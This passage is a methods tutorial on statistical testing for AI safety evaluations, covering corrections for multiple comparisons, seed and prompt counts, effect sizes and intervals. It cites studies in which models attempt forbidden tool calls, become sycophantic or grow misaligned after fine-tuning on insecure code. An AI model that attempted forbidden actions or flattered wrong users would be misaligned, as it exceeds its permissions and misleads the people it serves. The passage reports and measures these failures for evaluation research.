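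A team can most easily show that it chose its family of comparisons in advance by preregistering it, which means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. The plan should list the contrasts, the outcome, the unit of analysis, the test and the correction. It should also cover attempts that might go unreported. If the team trains five versions of X, scores them all on the 200 test prompts and reports the best, it has made at least five comparisons, even if the paper mentions only one. Choosing the version on a separate set of prompts avoids this problem.

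### Omnibus tests

An omnibus test is a single test of whether all the arms could be the same. Researchers often run one before comparing individual pairs.

The Friedman test does this with ranks. For each seed, the team ranks R alone, R+P and R+X from the lowest harmful-compliance rate to the highest, then adds up each arm's ranks. The sums are 22, 17 and 9. With n seeds and k arms, the statistic is

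χ² = 12 / [nk(k + 1)] × ΣR² − 3n(k + 1)

where ΣR² is the sum of the squared rank sums. Here it is 0.125 × 854 − 96 = 10.75, and the usual approximation gives a p-value of about 0.005. So the three arms are probably not all alike, but the test does not show which of them differ.

Repeated-measures ANOVA (analysis of variance) uses the rates themselves. It separates the variation between arms from the variation between seeds, then divides the variation between arms by what remains:

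F = mean square between arms / residual mean square

For the three arms, F is 16.6 with 2 and 14 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.0002. The standard F test assumes that the differences between each pair of arms have the same variance. That looks doubtful here, since the variance of the eight differences is 2.0 for (b) and 8.8 for (c). Follow-up tests that pool the residual variation would use a standard error of 0.86 points for both contrasts, whereas the separate standard errors are 0.50 for (b) and 1.05 for (c). Pooling would make the evidence for (c) look stronger than it is.

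Mandujano Reyes recommends an omnibus test followed by corrected pairwise comparisons, as Demšar did for classifiers. In an example with six language models and 1,497 shared questions, both omnibus tests gave p-values of about 0.0005. Of the 15 pairwise comparisons, 5 were significant before correction and 3 after Bonferroni or Holm correction. A mixed-effects model gave one of those three a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033.

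The second correction is still needed after a significant omnibus test. If the team included the base model among the arms, the omnibus test would almost certainly reject, because the base model answers 41.0% of the prompts. If the team then tested (b), (c) and (d) at 0.05 each, and all three null hypotheses were true, the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 15%.

A study with a few planned contrasts doesn't need an omnibus test, because Holm's procedure already controls the family-wise error rate. The statistics software company GraphPad explains in its guide that the procedure works on any set of p-values, not only as a follow-up to ANOVA. Requiring a significant omnibus test first could only block results that Holm would accept. This could easily happen with one effective adapter and nine useless ones, because the useless arms dilute the overall variation. Omnibus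 tests are more useful for leaderboards and large sweeps of settings, where researchers have no particular comparison in mind.

### Three studies that corrected

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs to related inputs, usually without human-written answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to models they had trained to misbehave in one of four ways. For each of the 28 combinations of method and misbehaviour, they counted the runs in which the misbehaviour decreased and used a two-sided sign test to compare the count with an even split. To correct for the 28 tests, they used a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.05/28, or about 0.00179.

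Thirteen combinations had raw p-values below 0.05, and six remained significant after correction. One of the six involved a method that trains a model on its own most confident answers. It reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) in only 4 of 27 runs, so it usually made the problem worse. Self-refinement, in which a model revises its own drafts, was among the seven that lost significance, although it reduced emergent misalignment in 21 of 27 runs (p = 0.0059). Holm would have kept the same six, because the seventh-smallest p-value would have needed to be below 0.0023. Benjamini-Hochberg would have kept 12.

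The unit of analysis was a training run, which is the right choice for a claim about a method. But a full set of 27 runs comes from only seven base models: five smaller ones with five seeds each and two larger ones with one seed each. Results can differ greatly between base models. Across the five methods that train on a model's own outputs, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and fell by an average of 0.2 points in its instruction-tuned version. A claim about new base models would therefore be supported by at most seven independent observations. Even if all seven changed in the same direction, the sign test would give p = 0.016, far above the corrected cut-off.

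Africa and Mani also pooled all seven methods in one test for each kind of misbehaviour, and did not correct these four tests for multiple comparisons. Correction would not have changed which results were significant, since the three significant p-values were all below 0.0005. The pooling is a bigger concern, because the 174 sycophancy runs came from about 27 starting models, each reused for several methods. If a starting model's measured sycophancy was too high by chance, every method applied to it would seem to reduce sycophancy.

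AI agents use tool calls to act on other systems, for example to look up patient records. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether six models attempted forbidden tool calls under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. Comparing each pair of prompts within each model gave 18 planned comparisons. All 18 had p-values below 0.05, and 16 were also below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0028 (0.05/18). The other two compared the neutral and tool-encouraging prompts, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.007) and Kimi K2.5 (p = 0.017).

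Holm's method would have kept all 18 results significant. After 16 rejections, the cut-offs for the last two p-values are 0.025 and 0.05, and both p-values are below them. But this depends on the p-values being accurate. Each rate came from about 756 interactions, which the test treated as independent even though they used only 84 different prompts. This is pseudoreplication, and it probably made the standard errors, and therefore the p-values, too small.

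Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this and checked its effect by keeping one randomly selected run per configuration, about 84 interactions per rate. Of the 16 surviving comparisons, 13 remained significant across 100 random selections, including all six between the neutral and safety prompts. The test also ignored that all three conditions used the same 84 prompts, an omission that would tend to make the standard errors too large. Averaging the answers to each prompt and comparing those averages in pairs would address both problems.

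In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code to see how often the insecure code caused broad, or "emergent", misalignment. With two seeds per model and one missing result, there were 23 tests. Seven showed significantly worse alignment after training on insecure code, and they report that six of these remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

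The p-values in their own table suggest that all seven should have remained. Six are below 0.001, and the seventh is 0.010. At rank 7 of 23, the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off is

0.05 × 7/23 = 0.015

Bonferroni or Holm would have removed the seventh result. A similar problem occurs in a second set of tests, based on the share of misaligned answers, where Schreiber and Goldstein count one result as no longer significant although they report a corrected p-value of 0.023, which is below 0.05. Neither discrepancy affects their main finding that only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds.

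The unit of analysis was a single completion, with three completions for each of 240 prompts. Each p-value therefore compares one insecure checkpoint with one secure checkpoint, and correcting for 23 tests does not make it evidence about the training recipe. Requiring a significant result from both seeds helps more, because the second seed at least repeats the training.

### The case against routine correction

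Some researchers reject correction altogether. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that it assumes by default that chance explains everything in the data, which is a poor assumption in a world full of real causes. He thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong, rather than miss important findings because they corrected for the number of tests. In 1998, Thomas Perneger added that the Bonferroni correction tests whether all the null hypotheses are true at once, which researchers seldom want to know, and that it makes the interpretation of one result depend on how many other tests they ran. He proposed that researchers instead describe which tests they ran and why.

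Perneger's objection about dependence has some force. The eight differences in contrast (c) are the same, and still average 3.94 points, whether or not the team also compared R with the placebo. But a correction can be read as a limit on how often a team that follows the procedure will report a false finding, rather than as a statement about those eight differences. This limit matters when researchers run 28 tests and put the smallest p-values in the abstract, because readers see a selected result and need to know how easily selection could have produced it.

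The complaint about testing all the null hypotheses at once applies less well to Holm's procedure, which gives a separate decision on each hypothesis and whose guarantee holds when some effects are real and others are not. It also misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni, although it still misses some.

Rothman's concern about missed findings is especially relevant to safety, where a missed harm can be worse than a false alarm. A stricter cut-off makes it harder to show that an adapter reduces harmful compliance, but also harder to show that one causes damage. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, call a checkpoint safe if the insecure model is not significantly less aligned than its secure counterpart. They tested about eight checkpoints per training run without correction. If they had corrected for those tests, more checkpoints would have counted as safe.

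The best policy therefore depends on what someone would do because of a significant result. The hypothetical team should use the Holm correction for any contrasts it wants to present as confirmed benefits, and publish the raw p-values alongside the adjusted ones. When it screens for side effects, it can leave the tests uncorrected, say so, and repeat the training to check any worrying result. Cartagena and Teixeira likewise left their unplanned analyses of subject areas and scenarios uncorrected and labelled them as exploratory.

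## How many seeds and prompts are needed

A team should calculate how many runs and prompts it needs before it trains anything. The calculation depends on the test and the correction for multiple comparisons, so the team has to choose those first. In the invented experiment, the difference in contrast (c) was 3.94 points, and the team wants to know whether eight seeds would have been enough to detect an effect half as large, about 2 points.

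### Whether the test can reach the threshold

An exact Wilcoxon test on n pairs cannot give a two-sided p-value below 2/2ⁿ, so that number has to be at or below the corrected threshold. For a Bonferroni correction at 0.05:

| Comparisons | Threshold | Pairs needed | Smallest p with that many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.0167 | 7 | 0.0156 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 8 | 0.0078 |
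| 10 | 0.005 | 9 | 0.0039 |
| 28 | 0.0018 | 11 | 0.0010 |

Holm's procedure needs just as many, because its smallest p-value has to pass the Bonferroni threshold before any other result can count.

With the minimum number of pairs, every pair has to favour the same arm for the result to be significant. With one more pair, the result can still be significant if the pair with the smallest difference favours the other arm. Contrast (c) had one such reversal, at seed 7, so its p-value was 0.0156, which misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. With nine pairs and the same single reversal, the p-value would have been 4/512, or 0.0078.

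### Power and the number of pairs

Passing this check makes a significant result possible, but not necessarily likely. If σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences, the mean of n differences has a standard error of σ/√n. A two-sided test at 0.05 rejects the null hypothesis when the mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all experiments would fall short. For 80% power, the usual target, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away from zero. Solving for n gives

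n ≈ ((z for alpha + z for power) / d)²

where d is the expected mean difference divided by σ. For a 2-point difference and a standard deviation of 3 points, close to the 2.97 in contrast (c), d is 0.667:

at 0.05: ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.667)² = 17.7, so 18 pairs

at 0.0125: ((2.50 + 0.84) / 0.667)² = 25.1, so 26 pairs

The formula treats the standard deviation as known. A t-test has to estimate it from the same runs, which raises the numbers to about 20 and 29. The Wilcoxon test needs roughly 5% more than the t-test if the differences follow a bell curve.

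Eight seeds were too few. A t-test on eight pairs would detect a true 2-point effect only 37% of the time at the 0.05 level and 16% of the time at the 0.0125 level.

The **minimum detectable effect** is the smallest true effect that a planned experiment would detect with the chosen power. For a paired t-test at 0.05, with 80% power and a standard deviation of 3 points:

| Pairs | Minimum detectable effect in points |
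|---|---|
| 3 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 2.0 |

Some published figures for the smallest detectable difference use a weaker definition. For HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang calculates the difference that would just reach p = 0.05. It is about 12 points for an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and many answers per problem. A true difference of that size has only about a 50% chance of producing a significant result. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 43% larger.

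### Choosing the standard deviation

The estimate of the standard deviation is usually the weakest part of the plan. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) show in *How Many Random Seeds?* that five pilot runs can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, which in their example reduced the recommended number of seeds from 17 to 7. They advise using at least 20 pilot runs and then training more seeds than the formula gives. For most fine-tuning teams, a pilot that large would cost more than the experiment itself.

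Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs, and calculated that they needed about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power. But the 95% interval for that standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The same formula gives 3 seeds per arm at the low end of that interval and about 400 at the high end. A team with so little data should calculate the number of seeds for several plausible standard deviations, and use estimates from similar published experiments where it can.

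The sample-size calculation should assume the smallest difference that would change what the team does. The difference measured in the pilot can easily be an overestimate because it comes from only a few runs.

The formula also assumes that the results roughly follow a bell curve. They apparently did not in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents. In its hardest setting, about 40% of the runs scored near 0.09 and the other 60% near 0.80, so the average was far from almost every run's score. This pattern is based on only ten runs.

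*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) recommends estimating power by simulation, which can handle cases like this. The team writes a program that simulates results with the effect and variation the team expects, runs the planned test on them, and repeats this thousands of times. The power is the share of repetitions that give a significant result in the right direction. For the ten-run example, the program could draw each run from one of two groups instead of from a bell curve.

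### When more prompts stop helping

In the earlier variance figures for contrast (c), each run's difference has a variance of 5.3 + 700/N, where N is the number of prompts. The first term is the variation between runs, which more prompts cannot reduce. These are the numbers of pairs that the simple formula gives for a 2-point effect on a fixed set of prompts:

| Prompts | Standard deviation in points | Pairs for 80% power at 0.05 |
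|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.4 | 38 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 25 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 18 |
| 400 | 2.7 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 12 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 11 |

Increasing the number of prompts from 50 to 200 saves 20 training runs per arm, but adding more beyond 1,000 saves at most one. The team should therefore compare the cost of another run with the cost of grading more responses, and stop adding prompts once variation between runs accounts for most of the total variation.

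Sampling more answers to each prompt has a similar limit. In Miller's example of two models that answer 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to less than 8. Even unlimited answers would leave it at about 6.6 points. Miller also calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions if the answers have no randomness, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. With one sampled answer per question and the randomness from the 198-question example, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 3,900 questions. These figures are for comparing two fixed models, not two training recipes.

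Adding training seeds can also fail to capture variation that comes from the training data. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* crossed three independent draws of training data with eight training seeds in each of three settings. Testing the same checkpoint again gave the same score, and the training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. The rest came from the data draw and from run-to-run variation that neither factor explained. If X's training examples matter this much, training eight copies of X on the same examples would miss an important source of variation. The team could give each seed a fresh sample of examples, but the differences would then probably vary more, so the experiment would need more pairs.

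### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

An underpowered study misses most real effects and tends to overstate the ones it finds. With eight pairs and a standard deviation of 3 points, the mean difference usually has to be at least about 2.5 points to be significant. If the true effect is 2 points, most experiments won't reach significance, and those that do will mostly be ones where chance raised the estimate.

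| True effect in points | Power with eight pairs at 0.05 | Average estimate when significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 37% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 90% | 4.2 |

When the true effect is 1 point, about 2% of the significant results favour the wrong arm. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call an exaggerated effect a Type M (magnitude) error and a reversed one a Type S (sign) error. If journals publish mainly significant results, a reader who averages a method's published effects will overestimate its true effect, even if every team ran its test correctly.

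Card and colleagues advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference. The calculation only restates the p-value, since a result at exactly 0.05 always gives roughly 50% power, and it uses an estimate that may be exaggerated. The table above avoids both problems because it uses true effects that the team chooses instead of the 3.94 points it observed.

### What published studies could detect

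Researchers have known for years that comparisons based on few seeds can be unreliable. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm and got p = 0.031. Reinforcement learning papers of the time typically used five seeds or fewer. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) simulated comparisons with one run per arm. According to Alderete and colleagues' summary, these comparisons showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real ones.

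Card and colleagues looked at test sets instead of runs, and predicted that only 46% of the reported comparisons on the language benchmarks they surveyed had adequate power. On SST-2, which has 1,821 test sentences, they estimated a minimum detectable effect of 1.02 points, while papers claiming a new record improved on their baselines by an average of 0.57 points.

Recent measurements suggest that small experiments are still a problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. With that much variation, an unpaired comparison at 80% power needs 16 seeds per arm to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Pairing runs that correlate at 0.7 would reduce each number by about 70%.

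Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed about 40 seeds per arm to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but could not run even the 11 needed for their largest effect. Alderete and colleagues used a much smaller model, so they could run up to 15 seeds, and reported gaps of 2 to 3 points.

Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, compared methods that reduce how much data clients send in federated fine-tuning, where several clients train adapters on their own data and a server combines the adapters. Franklin used three seeds and acknowledges that the tests have very low power. Three seeds were still enough to detect the largest differences. One method's loss (prediction error, where lower is better) on held-out text was 0.0182 below another's, more than 20 times the standard deviation between seeds, and the paired t-test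 gave p = 0.0004.

The smaller differences were harder to judge. Two of the methods differed on held-out text with p = 0.026, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083 for six comparisons. On a larger model, the same two methods had almost identical final training losses (p = 0.997). But the 95% interval for the difference ran from about −0.0114 to 0.0114, which includes the 0.0043 difference in training loss found on the smaller model. With that much variation, three pairs would detect a true difference of 0.0043 only about 16% of the time, and the minimum detectable effect was about 0.015. Franklin therefore does not present the result as evidence that the methods are equivalent.

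### With only three runs

A team that can do only three runs per arm should choose one primary contrast in advance, because each additional contrast makes the significance threshold stricter. In the invented experiment, the primary contrast would be (c).

It should also report an interval instead of just calling the result significant or not. With only seeds 1 to 3, the mean difference in contrast (c) would be 3.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.0 to 7.7 and p = 0.08 in a paired t-test. The interval shows that the data are compatible with both slight harm and a large benefit. Calling this "no significant effect" would hide the possible large benefit.

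The team can still make strong claims about the checkpoints it has trained. It can name each one, compare the arms prompt by prompt with McNemar's test, and correct for testing three pairs of checkpoints. For these claims, it makes sense to spend money on prompts instead of runs. If two checkpoints disagree on 9% of the prompts, a single test at the 0.05 level with 200 prompts has a minimum detectable effect of about 6 points. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,800 prompts.

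The team should not keep adding runs until p falls below 0.05. This practice, called **optional stopping**, raises the false-positive rate because each new test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. For example, the team might stop after seed 4, when the p-value for contrast (c) would drop from 0.08 to 0.035. A team that repeats the sign test after every run from the sixth to the twelfth gets a false positive 7.1% of the time, although none of the seven tests has a rate above 3.9% on its own. For a test on a normally distributed average, testing at the 0.05 level at five equally spaced points during data collection raises the rate to about 14%. A team willing to keep adding runs indefinitely would eventually get a significant result even if X did nothing.

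Islam compared how much two methods vary between runs. The early difference, which later vanished, had a p-value of 0.03 after three runs of each method and 0.60 after four.

A team can legitimately add runs if it plans the extra test in advance. It could test contrast (c) after eight seeds at the 0.025 level and, if the result is not significant, test all the data again after sixteen seeds at 0.025. By the union bound, the chance of a false positive across both tests is at most 5%. If the team did not plan a second test, it can treat the first runs as a pilot, train a fixed number of new seeds, and test only those.

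## Reporting the size of the effect

A p-value does not measure how much safer a model became, which is why contrasts (a) and (b) could have the same p-value despite very different drops. The first number to report is therefore the difference in its original unit, with an interval. For contrast (c), the share of harmful prompts answered was 3.94 percentage points lower in R+X than in the placebo arm, R+P, with a 95% interval from 1.46 to 6.42.

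On prompts like these, X's correct pairing of refusals with prompts would prevent about 39 harmful answers per 1,000, with a plausible range of 15 to 64. Someone deciding whether to use X can weigh that against the cost of training it or any increase in over-refusal.

### Other measures of the same difference

Papers often report other effect sizes. In the table, p₀ is the average rate for R+P (0.153) and p₁ is the average rate for R+X (0.114).

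| Measure | Formula | Contrast (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | p₀ − p₁ | 3.94 points |
| Relative reduction | (p₀ − p₁) / p₀ | 26% |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)] | 0.71 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √p₀ − 2 arcsin √p₁ | 0.12 |
| d for paired differences (d_z) | mean difference / SD of the differences | 1.33 |
| The same with Hedges' correction | d_z × [1 − 3/(4 × df − 1)] | 1.18 |
| d with the average SD (d_av) | mean difference / average of the two arms' SDs | 1.36 |
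| Matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation | (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋) | 0.94 |

SD stands for standard deviation, df for degrees of freedom (7 here), and W₊ and W₋ for the positive and negative rank sums from the Wilcoxon test.

**The relative reduction** is the drop divided by the starting rate. It can make a small change look large, since a fall from 0.40% to 0.30% is a 25% reduction but prevents only one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts. It also depends on which outcome the team counts. Harmful answers fell by 26%, but the share of prompts without one rose by only 5%, from 84.7% to 88.6%.

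**The odds ratio** avoids that problem. The odds are the number of harmful answers per harmless one, and they fell from 0.181 to 0.128, a ratio of 0.71. Counting harmless answers instead would only invert the ratio to 1/0.71. Readers often mistake a change in odds for a change in the rate. The two changes are close when harmful answers are rare, but for contrast (a) the odds fell by 82% and the rate by 72%.

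**Cohen's h** stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where rates have less room to vary. A drop of 3.94 percentage points gives an h of 0.08 if it starts from 50% and 0.24 if it starts from 5%.

The two versions of d, d_z and d_av, divide the difference by different standard deviations. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends d_z for power calculations. It equals t/√n, here 3.75/√8, and is the d in the earlier sample-size formula. It tends to be too large in small samples, so Hedges' correction reduces it, here by 11%. For comparing studies, Lakens recommends d_av, also with Hedges' correction, because it ignores the pairing and so is similar to the figure an unpaired experiment would give.

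A common rule is that d_z exceeds d_av when the two arms correlate above 0.5. For contrast (c), the correlation is 0.70, but d_z is slightly smaller than d_av. This is because the rule assumes that the arms vary equally, and R+P varies about twice as much as R+X. In such cases, Lakens recommends Glass's Δ, which divides by the control arm's standard deviation. This gives 1.00, whereas dividing by R+X's standard deviation would give 2.13. If a paper reports "d" without the formula, readers can't tell which of these measures it used.

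**The rank-biserial correlation** is the share of the total ranks that favours X minus the share that favours the placebo. *FedMamba-ChebKAN*, a study of fault detection in industrial machines, used it with an exact Wilcoxon test on eight seeds, the same design as here. The correlation reaches its maximum of 1.00 whenever every pair favours the same arm, so it is 1.00 for both the 29.63 points in contrast (a) and the 4.56 in contrast (b). *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests* (Peres, 2025) also describes the probability of superiority, which for paired data without ties is the share of pairs that favour one arm. For contrast (c) it is 7/8, or 87.5%. This measure is easier to explain, but it ignores the size of the differences.

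### Why the same result can look small and large

Jacob Cohen suggested calling values of d and h small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8. By these conventions, the effect in contrast (c) is below the threshold for small when measured by h (0.12) and well above the threshold for large when measured by d_z (1.33).

The two measures compare the same 3.94 points with very different amounts of variation. A single response either is harmful or isn't. At the average rate of the two arms, 13.3%, the standard deviation of one response is

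√(0.133 × 0.867) = 0.34, or 34 points

and 3.94/34 is 0.12, almost exactly h. In contrast, d_z divides by 2.97 points, the standard deviation of the eight run-level differences. Each run averages 200 responses, so most of the variation between single responses has already cancelled out.

This means that d_z depends on the size of the test set. The table uses the earlier variance of 5.3 + 700/N for N prompts and keeps the average difference at 3.94 points:

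| Prompts per run | SD of the differences in points | d_z | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 1.33 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.61 | 0.12 |
| Unlimited | 2.3 | 1.71 | 0.12 |

Two teams could train identical adapters and report a "medium" and a "large" effect because one used 20 prompts and the other used 50.

This problem doesn't usually arise in studies of people. Peres gives an example where sedentary and active people differ by 0.3 mmol/L in fasting glucose, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The p-value is 0.278 with 10 people per group and 0.014 with 50, but d is 0.50 both times, because how much people differ doesn't depend on how many are recruited. In contrast, adding prompts to every training run changes how much the runs appear to differ.

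### What the conventional labels are worth

Cohen advised readers to avoid his labels if they had better information from their own field. Lakens calls the benchmarks arbitrary and notes that an intervention with a d of 0.1 could matter a great deal if it reliably reduced suicides. Peres gives the opposite example, in which a d of 0.8 corresponds to a clinically negligible glucose difference of 0.2 mmol/L.

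The labels work especially badly in the invented experiment. The whole training programme lowered harmful compliance from 41.0% to 11.4%, yet the h of 0.70 counts as only a "medium" effect. With d_z, every significant result is "large", because a paired t-test on eight runs is significant at the 0.05 level only if d_z is at least 0.84.

Conventional thresholds for the rank-biserial correlation make it even easier to call an effect "large". Peres lists two conventions, which set the threshold at 0.43 and 0.50. If X and the placebo were equivalent, a quarter of experiments with eight pairs would still produce a correlation of at least 0.50 in either direction.

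The team should therefore leave the labels out. Comparing the 3.94-point difference with other differences on the same prompts is more informative. It is about an eighth of the drop from the base model to R+X and about six times the drop from adding the placebo to R.

### Intervals from a few runs

The t interval for contrast (c) is

3.94 ± 2.36 × 1.05 = 1.46 to 6.42

The multiplier is 2.36 instead of the familiar 1.96 because the team estimated the standard deviation from only eight differences. Other methods give different intervals:

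| Method | Interval in points |
|---|---|
| t interval | 1.46 to 6.42 |
| Normal approximation, ± 1.96 standard errors | 1.88 to 6.00 |
| Percentile bootstrap over seeds | about 2.0 to 5.8 |
| Hodges-Lehmann | 1.25 to 6.75 |

If the differences follow a bell curve, a 95% interval based on the normal approximation contains the true value only about 91% of the time with eight runs and 81% with three.

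**The percentile bootstrap** resamples the seeds like the earlier cluster bootstrap, but takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the resampled means. It doesn't assume a bell curve, but its intervals are too narrow when there are few runs, partly because resampling can't produce values more extreme than those observed. With only seeds 1 to 3, the bootstrap interval would run from 1.5 to 5.0, the smallest and largest of the three differences. If the differences are symmetric, the true value falls outside the range of three observations a quarter of the time. The t interval for those seeds is much wider, from −1.0 to 7.7.

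The bootstrap can also give an interval with no width. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, a comparison of chatbots' answers to dental patients, used 5,000 bootstrap samples to calculate intervals for the rank-biserial correlation. For contrast (b), this method would give an interval from 1.00 to 1.00, because every difference is positive and so every resample contains only positive differences.

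The Hodges-Lehmann interval is the confidence interval that corresponds to the Wilcoxon test. The team sorts the 36 averages behind the pseudomedian and drops the three smallest and three largest, which leaves an interval from 1.25 to 6.75. Its exact coverage is 96.1% if the differences are symmetric. With five pairs, even the full range of averages has only 93.75% coverage, so the method cannot give a 95% interval.

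For contrast (c), the t interval is a reasonable choice because it is built around the mean difference and nearly agrees with the Hodges-Lehmann interval. Like the test, it applies to new runs on the same 200 prompts. An interval for new runs on new prompts, based on the earlier standard error of 1.41 points, would be at least as wide as 1.2 to 6.7.

The standardised measures need intervals too, and theirs can be very wide. For d_z, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3.

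Arawjo (2026), *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, criticizes AI companies for usually drawing chart error bars that extend one standard error to either side, often without saying so. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time in large samples (65% with eight runs), but viewers tend to assume it almost certainly does. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% confidence intervals.

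Even intervals can mislead if the chart shows each arm separately. The interval is 12.0% to 18.6% for R+P and 9.8% to 12.9% for R+X. These overlap, although the interval for the paired difference excludes zero. The team should plot the eight paired differences and their interval instead.

### Intervals from a few prompts

A team might also report how often one checkpoint answers prompts in one small category. The usual confidence interval for this rate relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using this interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

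One study simulated 80,000 tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and known true success rates, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with fewer questions, and bootstrap intervals had the same problem.

They recommend two replacements for a single rate. One is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed rate, N the number of prompts and z is 1.96,

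[p + z²/2N ± z √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

The other is Bayesian and starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates this with the data. If the model answers k of N prompts, the result is a Beta(1 + k, 1 + N − k) distribution, and the interval contains its middle 95%. They also tested the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least its stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

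Suppose R+X answers none of 20 role-play prompts. The table compares that case with R's 35 answers out of 200 at seed 1.

| Method | 0 of 20 | 35 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual CLT interval | 0% to 0% | 12.2% to 22.8% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% | 12.9% to 23.4% |
| Bayesian | 0.1% to 16.1% | 12.9% to 23.4% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 16.8% | 12.5% to 23.5% |

The choice of interval hardly matters when the model complies with 35 of 200 requests. But when it complies with 0 of 20, the usual interval contains only zero, which implies that the model will never comply, while the other intervals include rates as high as one in six. This is a particular danger in safety research, where a good result often means no harmful answers at all.

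For two models tested on the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues propose a paired Bayesian method. It draws 10,000 combinations of two success rates and a correlation, weights each combination by how well it predicts the observed pairs of answers, and computes an interval from the weighted differences between the two rates. In their simulations of small tests, every non-Bayesian interval they tried for this comparison fell well short of its stated coverage. So did intervals based on the clustered standard errors that Miller recommends for related questions.

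The design of these simulations partly favours the Bayesian intervals. For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates uniformly between 0% and 100%, as their Bayesian method assumes, so its average coverage had to be right. When they simulated models that were mostly very good or mostly very bad, the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual interval's. That check is more relevant to safety tests, where most rates are close to zero.

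They also criticize t intervals, which were uselessly wide for small tests with right-or-wrong answers. That criticism does not apply to the interval for contrast (c), because its eight observations are differences between rates rather than right-or-wrong answers.

A better interval for one checkpoint also doesn't cover variation between runs. Buran and Čadek note in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially for AI agents. The Wilson interval assumes binomial variation, so it would be too narrow for a claim about such repeated evaluations.

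### Setting a minimum size

A very sensitive test can find significant differences that are too small to matter. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Alignment Forecasting* when they built AlignmentForecastBench, a benchmark for predicting whether fine-tuning will make a model misbehave. Its more than 5,000 questions cover 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy. To score the forecasts, the team needed a rule for deciding whether each failure mode had really increased.

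They measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its score on a question was the share of those times it chose the misaligned option. They compared each fine-tuned model with its base model using a one-sided paired Wilcoxon test on the 200 questions.

According to Chen and colleagues, an average shift of about 0.005, or 20 answers out of 4,000, can be significant in this test. Suppose 20 questions each gained one misaligned answer and the other 180 stayed the same. If the test drops the unchanged questions, as is usual, the 20 remaining differences all point the same way and p is about one in a million.

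They therefore count a failure mode as having emerged only if it passes two gates. The Wilcoxon test must give p < 0.05, and the average shift must also exceed a floor:

τ = μ̂ + K σ̂

To set the floor, they fine-tuned each model on six benign datasets of factual questions and answers about education, health, geography, law, astronomy and music theory. For each failure mode, μ̂ is the model's average shift across these six fine-tunes and σ̂ is the standard deviation. The floor measures how much the model drifts when the training data should do no harm.

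For example, suppose six benign fine-tunes shift a model's deception score by 0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.0, 0.3 and 0.1 points. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation 0.19, so with K = 2 the floor is 0.52 points. An increase of 0.5 points would not count, even if it were statistically significant.

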